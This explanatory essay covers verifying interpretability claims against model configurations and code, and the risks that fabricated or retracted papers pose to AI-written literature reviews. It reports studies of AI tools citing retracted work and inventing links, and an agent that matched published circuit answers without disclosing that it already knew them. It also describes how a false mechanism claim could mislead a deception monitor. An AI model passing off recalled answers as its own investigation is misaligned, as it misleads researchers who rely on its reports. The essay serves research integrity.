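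The reader then compares the model in the paper with the model in the authors' code by searching the repository for every model name, including defaults, fallbacks and saved notebook output. If the code loads a different model, the reader asks the author which command and which version of the code produced the main result. The published code may not be the code that ran, and the reader can check this only from the logs.

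How the code selects a head is also worth checking. In Python, indexing head 14 in a model with twelve heads raises an error, but a slice meant to contain only head 14 comes back empty without an error. An ablation that uses such a slice changes nothing, yet the script still prints an accuracy.

Finally, the reader can read the problems other users have reported on the repository's GitHub page. *ReproRepo* (2026) uses such reports to test AI agents, because people often file one when they get stuck reproducing a paper. But a page with no reports is only weak evidence that the code matches the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched 10,636 reports from 1,890 repositories and found only 42 confirmed conflicts between paper and code.

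### Within hours or days: one central ablation

A full reproduction is rarely necessary. The reader can choose the one ablation that the main claim depends on and run it in this order:

1. Run the authors' own script on the intact model. If the accuracy already differs from the paper's, the set-up is different, and the ablation can't yet test the claim.
2. Ablate the named component.
3. Ablate the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. This control would expose a circuit like the one with only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation.
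4. Apply the paper's method to copies of the network with random weights.

The random-weight control should measure the difference between the two answers' scores rather than accuracy. A random network performs at about chance, so an ablation has almost no accuracy to remove. But the network still scores one answer slightly higher than the other, and patching a head changes that difference. The reader can therefore compare the share of the difference that the method attributes to a few heads in the random networks with the share in the trained one.

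A rerun can catch invented results, results from the wrong component, and effects that any ablation would produce. But it can miss a mistaken interpretation of a real effect, and it tests only one of the paper's claims. If the numbers don't match, the reader should ask for the random seed, the list of prompts, and the log of the original run.

### The procedure applied to one abstract

This abstract is constructed for illustration:

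> We explain how Pythia-410M chooses between singular and plural verbs. Using activation patching, we identify 31 attention heads, 8.1% of the model's total. Head 11 of layer 14 carries the subject's number to the last position, and the MLP in layer 14 converts it into the verb form. Our evidence is that patching the head changes the MLP's output. Ablating the head lowers accuracy on 500 prompts from 91.3% to 58.4%.

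These checks take minutes. The name Pythia-410M identifies the design but not the exact checkpoint, because EleutherAI released the model at many stages of training and also in a version trained on deduplicated data. The check can continue because all of these have 24 layers of 16 heads. Head 11 of layer 14 exists whether the paper counts from 0 or from 1. The reported share of heads is also possible, since 31 of 384 is 8.07%. This example assumes that all the references exist.

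With 500 prompts, an accuracy of 58.4% matches 292 correct answers, but no whole number of correct answers gives 91.3%, since 456 give 91.2% and 457 give 91.4%. The 91.3% may be an average over several runs, or it may exclude some prompts.

An hour is enough to check the reported patching effect against the configuration file for Pythia-410M. The file sets `use_parallel_residual` to true, which means attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so head 11 can't affect the MLP in its own layer. The reported effect therefore contradicts the architecture. A different way of counting layers can't explain the contradiction, because the head and the MLP have the same layer number, but a typing error could if the intended MLP was the one in layer 15.

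The authors' repository offers another explanation:

```
try:
    model = load_model("pythia-410m")
except OSError:
    model = load_model("gpt2-medium")
```

GPT-2 medium also has 24 layers of 16 heads, so every head number and percentage in the abstract fits it equally well. Each layer runs attention before the MLP, so the reported connection exists in this model.

The script also drops every prompt whose subject takes more than one token. The two models split text differently, so the number of prompts left depends on the model. Suppose 473 prompts remain with GPT-2's tokens and 488 with Pythia's. Then 432 and 276 correct answers out of 473 give the two reported accuracies, but no whole number of correct answers out of 488 gives 91.3%. This points to GPT-2 medium, but it isn't proof, because the reported accuracies could be averages over several runs.

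The checks that take hours involve running the script on both models. In Pythia-410M, patching head 11 leaves the output of the layer 14 MLP unchanged, as the design requires. Suppose that in GPT-2 medium the ablation lowers accuracy from 91.3% to 58.4%, while ablating any of 20 random heads lowers it by less than three points, and that the paper's patching method gives a weaker result on each of 20 copies with random weights.

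The claim about Pythia-410M is then false as written, but the ablation result is probably real and comes from GPT-2 medium. The rerun supports the claim that head 11 is important, but showing that the MLP converts the subject's number into a verb form would need a separate test.

### How to report a contradiction

A report to the authors should contain the claim, the conflicting fact and a question that they can answer. For this example, it could read:

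> According to the abstract, patching head 11 of layer 14 in Pythia-410M changes the output of the layer 14 MLP. In the model's published design, that MLP does not receive the head's output. Your script loads GPT-2 medium if Pythia-410M fails to load. Which model produced the results, and could you share the log?

The message should mention that the script has a fallback, without asserting that the fallback caused the error. It should also link to the versions of the configuration file and script that the reader checked, because either can change later. It shouldn't include a guess about whether AI wrote the paper, because the contradiction exists either way.

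The wording should be weaker if the evidence concerns a label and not the architecture. Haklay and colleagues tested head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which an earlier paper had described as attending to the previous token. Across 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They wrote that this raises the question of whether the label is right. The measurement doesn't support a stronger claim, because the head may behave differently on the earlier paper's task.

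Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that conflicts between paper and code often have harmless causes, and they stress that a conflict doesn't imply negligence or misconduct. A paper's authors may have updated the code after writing the paper or simplified the description for readability, or one person may have written the paper and another the code. If the authors don't reply, the reader can still publish the contradiction and the evidence for it, but the authors' silence isn't evidence of fraud.

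## What unreliable papers do to automated literature reviews in safety research

A reader who checks a single paper can stop on finding a contradiction and write to the authors. A literature review draws on dozens or hundreds of papers, and its readers seldom reopen them. If an AI system writes the review, a false claim about a model's mechanism may reach those readers before anyone has checked it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI research systems, warns that a result misattributed during literature review carries over unnoticed into later ideas and papers.

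### How an AI literature review works

Most systems follow four steps:

1. **Search:** the system turns a question into queries and sends them to an index of papers, such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar.
2. **Selection:** a language model reads each result, often only its title and abstract, and keeps those that look relevant.
3. **Extraction:** the model takes notes on each remaining paper, such as its main claims, its methods and the models it studied.
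4. **Synthesis:** the model combines the notes into a text with citations.

The architecture check belongs in the extraction step. Suppose a paper reports that head 14 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small copies names, although the model has only twelve heads per layer. Search and selection would miss the error because they test only for relevance. During extraction, a system with the full text could catch it by checking the model's configuration file. By the synthesis step it may be too late, because the notes may have shortened the claim to "attention heads copy names in GPT-2 small". That statement is true, so readers would have no reason to check the false finding the review cites for it.

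Abstracts seldom give head numbers or the exact checkpoint, so a system that reads only abstracts usually can't run the check. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on a literature they already knew, 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Their search results for the phrase give an idea of how much abstracts leave out. There were 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full texts.

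The best of five AI tools found 42 of the 102 articles, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, one coding agent found 82 articles instead of 42, and another found 79 instead of 15, so lack of access explains much of the shortfall. Paywalls should matter less in interpretability, where most papers, including the unreliable ones, are free to read.

Three tools then received the full text of all 102 articles. They correctly identified the 18 that study the Spanish plume, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that only mention it in the same group. At the upper end, the group would contain about 66 passing mentions and 18 real studies. In interpretability, a tool that made the same mistake would count papers that only mention a circuit in their introduction as further evidence for it.

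Two experts judged the tools' syntheses largely accurate but found little insight in them. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), which tested AI systems on each step separately, also found that performance dropped most in interpretation and in synthesis across sources. One difficulty is deciding what counts as separate evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against treating papers as independent if they analyse the same data. For example, five papers that reuse one published list of name-copying heads add little evidence that the list is right.

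### Retracted papers and invented references

Retracted papers are a good test of whether AI tools detect unreliable sources, because the warning is already public. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether the journal had retracted it, and explain why.

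ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct answers for each of 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, didn't do this for any paper. Each tool's topic overviews included between 2 and 8 of the papers without a warning. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three models one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question. A model can't repeat the claims of a paper it doesn't find, so DeepSeek's low count doesn't show that it was the most careful.

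Language models rarely recognise retracted papers without a web search. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models recognised between 12% and 18% of them as retracted. Wrong answers often included the justification that the abstract didn't mention a retraction.

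Invented references seem to have become less common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. *BizSage* (2026) reports no invented references among 894 from its own system for business research, and seven in total from two competing systems. However, about 40% of one competitor's real references came from unrelated fields, and checking only whether a work exists would not catch these.

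Web links were less reliable, at least in systems from 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive had no copy of the page. By this measure, ten systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, together invented 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight simpler search tools. Most of this gap comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of the pair's links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

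In another test, three models could call a link checker while they worked, and fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were dead. The checker can't verify that a working page supports the claim that cites it.

### False and invented authors in search indexes

Automated review tools rely on indexes that contain papers with false authors. In November 2026, Times Higher Education reported on three journals that publish AI-written papers under the names of well-known researchers. 凤凰网's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among those researchers. All three are prominent in AI safety, so a tool that gives weight to an author's reputation could rank such a paper above genuine work.

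Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert of a paper falsely attributed to him. He complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, which replied that the article was gone. The paper was still online under another person's name, and two days later the name changed again. The journals' web addresses date from 2026, although their archives contain papers supposedly published years earlier.

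Other papers have authors who never existed. Language models tend to produce the same few names when asked for a fictional expert. Claude models, for instance, often paired "Elena Vasquez" with "Marcus Chen". In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used these names to find AI-written papers. Their search led to 1,655 records attributed to two nonexistent journals on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

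Each record has a working DOI, the identifier that libraries and search engines use for papers. Anyone with a free Zenodo account can create one, as Maiberg (2026) explains in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*. Brzozowski and Chung also found that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index papers by invented authors without verifying them.

A tool could catch most of the Zenodo records without reading their text, by comparing their listed publication dates with the DOI registry's timestamps. The listed dates range from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the records were registered in March and April 2026. Author names are a weaker signal, because real people are called Elena Vasquez and newer Claude models produce the name less often.

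Neither investigation measured how often AI review tools retrieve these papers, and neither reports an interpretability paper among them.

### When several AI reviewers agree

If a false paper contradicts a sound one, a careful reviewer would ask which to believe. The closest evidence on how AI systems handle such conflicts comes from peer review. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier methods for combining several reviews of a paper mostly treat all the reviewers' evidence as equally reliable. A literature review tool that did the same with papers would give a fabricated measurement as much weight as a real one.

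Asking several models for a verdict helps less than asking the same number of human reviewers. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences and compared the results with the original human reviews. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses humans had raised.

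The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers. If every pair of reviewers has errors with correlation ρ, the average of *n* scores is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of further reviewers could raise this above 3.3.

The study also used nine AI adjudicators, which read the reviews and decided whether to accept each paper. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that in one case all nine read AI reviews and accepted a paper that the conference had rejected. Most of them rejected it when given the human reviews instead. Overall, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

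Part of this difference could arise because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews. The conference may also have been wrong about some of the papers. So the result is better evidence that the adjudicators share errors than that they accept bad papers.

Language models also share errors outside peer review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Human reviews are not fully independent either. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have overlapped more in content since language models became widespread, including reviews that a text detector doesn't flag.

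An AI review can also mention an error without giving the paper a lower score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) edited papers to include five numbers that contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell. A literature review tool that ranks papers by an AI quality score could therefore rank a paper highly even if the review mentions "head 14 of GPT-2 small", a model with only 12 heads per layer.

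### What is different about safety research

Safety research spreads largely through preprints and forum posts, which makes corrections harder to find. Journals publish retraction notices and databases collect them, but a forum post has at most an edit or a critical comment. Preprint authors can withdraw a paper, and the WithdrarXiv dataset lists more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024, according to *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*. But even a badly wrong paper carries no such mark unless its authors withdraw it. Since the tools often missed formal retractions, they would probably do worse with corrections that appear only in comment threads.

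Behavioural tests can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so a developer might cite interpretability research as well. If a paper falsely reported that a model can deceive users only through three attention heads, a review might recommend monitoring those heads. The monitor could then miss deception that runs through other parts of the model, and the developer would have more confidence in the model than before.

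The third difference is that AI agents now do some of the research. The agents in FARS start from the existing literature, and some of their papers were about AI safety. A later system could base its own paper on a false claim in one of these without any person having read either paper. It could also test the claim and refute it, if it runs a new experiment.

### Recalling a circuit or rediscovering it

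A review would be wrong to count an agent's replication as independent support for a published mechanism if the agent already had the answer. Haklay and colleagues had an agent explain the components of six published circuits, and examined whether it already had the answer for the one that copies names in GPT-2 small.

They asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, what it knew about the circuit, without letting it run experiments. The model listed the groups of heads with their layer and head numbers and described their roles. Every head on the list exists in GPT-2 small, so an architecture check couldn't show whether the list was recalled or measured.

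While working as the agent, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. A reader looking for copied wording would therefore have missed that the model knew the published answers. Even so, the agent's answers didn't perfectly match them.

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results that the agent received:

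(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

The agent sees the real data at α = 0 and only shuffled data at α = 1. Accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent used the data, since an agent that relied purely on memory would do equally well at every setting. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because memory made up for the noise or because the agent could still detect the pattern despite it.

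The agent also did no better overall than the same model did when it was given a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments, so matching the published answer is poor evidence that an agent investigated anything.

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. The test scores an agent's grouping of heads by whether heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. In four of the five tasks they analysed this way, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the experts' groupings. In the fifth, name copying in Pythia-160M, a grouping's score had almost no relationship to its agreement with the experts.

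The agent wasn't always just reciting, since its experiments cast doubt on some published labels. But all six accounts came from real research and the study didn't include a fabricated circuit, so it can't show whether an agent would confirm a false account it had read in training.

### The chance that a review includes a false claim

Nobody knows what share of interpretability papers contain a false mechanism claim, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If the share is *p*, and a filter removes a share *s* of those papers, the chance that at least one remains among *n* candidates is

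1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))ⁿ

For 100 papers this gives:

| Share of papers with a false mechanism | No filter | Filter that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 63% | 33% |
| 3% | 95% | 70% |

Bianchi and colleagues measured the 60% detection rate for mistakes of every kind. An architecture check alone would probably catch a far smaller share of false mechanisms, because most of them are possible in the model's architecture.

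A second filter that also catches 60% would lower the 33% chance to 15% if its misses are independent of the first filter's, but wouldn't lower it at all if it misses exactly the same papers. Language models share many errors, so using a second model would probably leave the chance above 15%. A configuration file or a rerun of the code is a better second check because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

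The formula also assumes that false claims are spread evenly. If a few authors produce most of them, fewer reviews would contain false claims, but those reviews would contain more of them.

A review can include a false claim without being harmed by it, for example if it only cites the paper in a list of related work, or if ten other papers support the same conclusion. Suppose that one in five included false claims affects a conclusion, and that one in five of those conclusions affects a decision. With *p* = 1% and no filter, a review of 100 papers then has about a 4% chance of leading to a wrong decision because of a false claim, compared with a 63% chance of including at least one. Both fractions are invented, and they would be higher for a narrow question with only two or three papers.

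### Checks that people skip

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can check every paper, whereas people check very few. At the pace of the human judges in Bai and colleagues' study, checking the 100 papers in a review would take 220 hours. At the 2026 AAAI conference, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that went to full review.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that ChatGPT did some of the judging, and that the editors who did the rest hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. But Li agrees that AI is good at spotting errors. He reports that AAAI authors complained most about weak judgment of the big picture, and an architecture check doesn't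 need that kind of judgment.

General requests to find errors work badly, however. Thelwall asked offline models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. They flagged between 58% and almost all of the articles, depending on the model and journal. He checked 30 of the articles by hand and found a plausible error in only two. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them and another for all of them. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. A literature review that filtered papers this way would exclude many sound ones and still include some false ones.

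AI is better suited to the narrower task of checking papers against the architecture of the model studied. A language model could extract the checkpoint, layer and head numbers from each paper, and an ordinary program could compare them with the checkpoint's configuration file. The language model could still misread a paper, for instance by missing that it counts layers from 1, so a person should spend a few minutes checking each flagged claim. The check would find only contradictions with the architecture, but it would cover papers that nobody checks now.

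### Documented harm and feared harm

Some harm is well documented. Journals have published papers under the names of researchers who didn't write them. One 2023 paper, falsely credited to Diomidis Spinellis, a professor in Athens, was cited three times within months, according to Ifeng (凤凰网). A New York court sanctioned a lawyer in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

The tests of AI tools recorded errors in the tools' answers but not what people did with those answers. Labenbacher and colleagues, for example, counted how often tools presented retracted papers without a warning. They didn't study the people who used such answers, and a researcher who opened one of the papers might have seen the retraction notice.

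The larger fears are about future effects. *PseudoBench* (2026) warns that companies or political groups could mass-produce fabricated papers to influence policy. In safety research, an AI review could repeat a false claim about a model's mechanism, and a developer could rely on it when deciding whether to release the model. These studies don't document such a case. They also don't document the opposite harm, in which an automated filter mistakes an unfamiliar term, such as "attention" in a Mamba paper, for an error, and the review leaves out a correct warning about a model.
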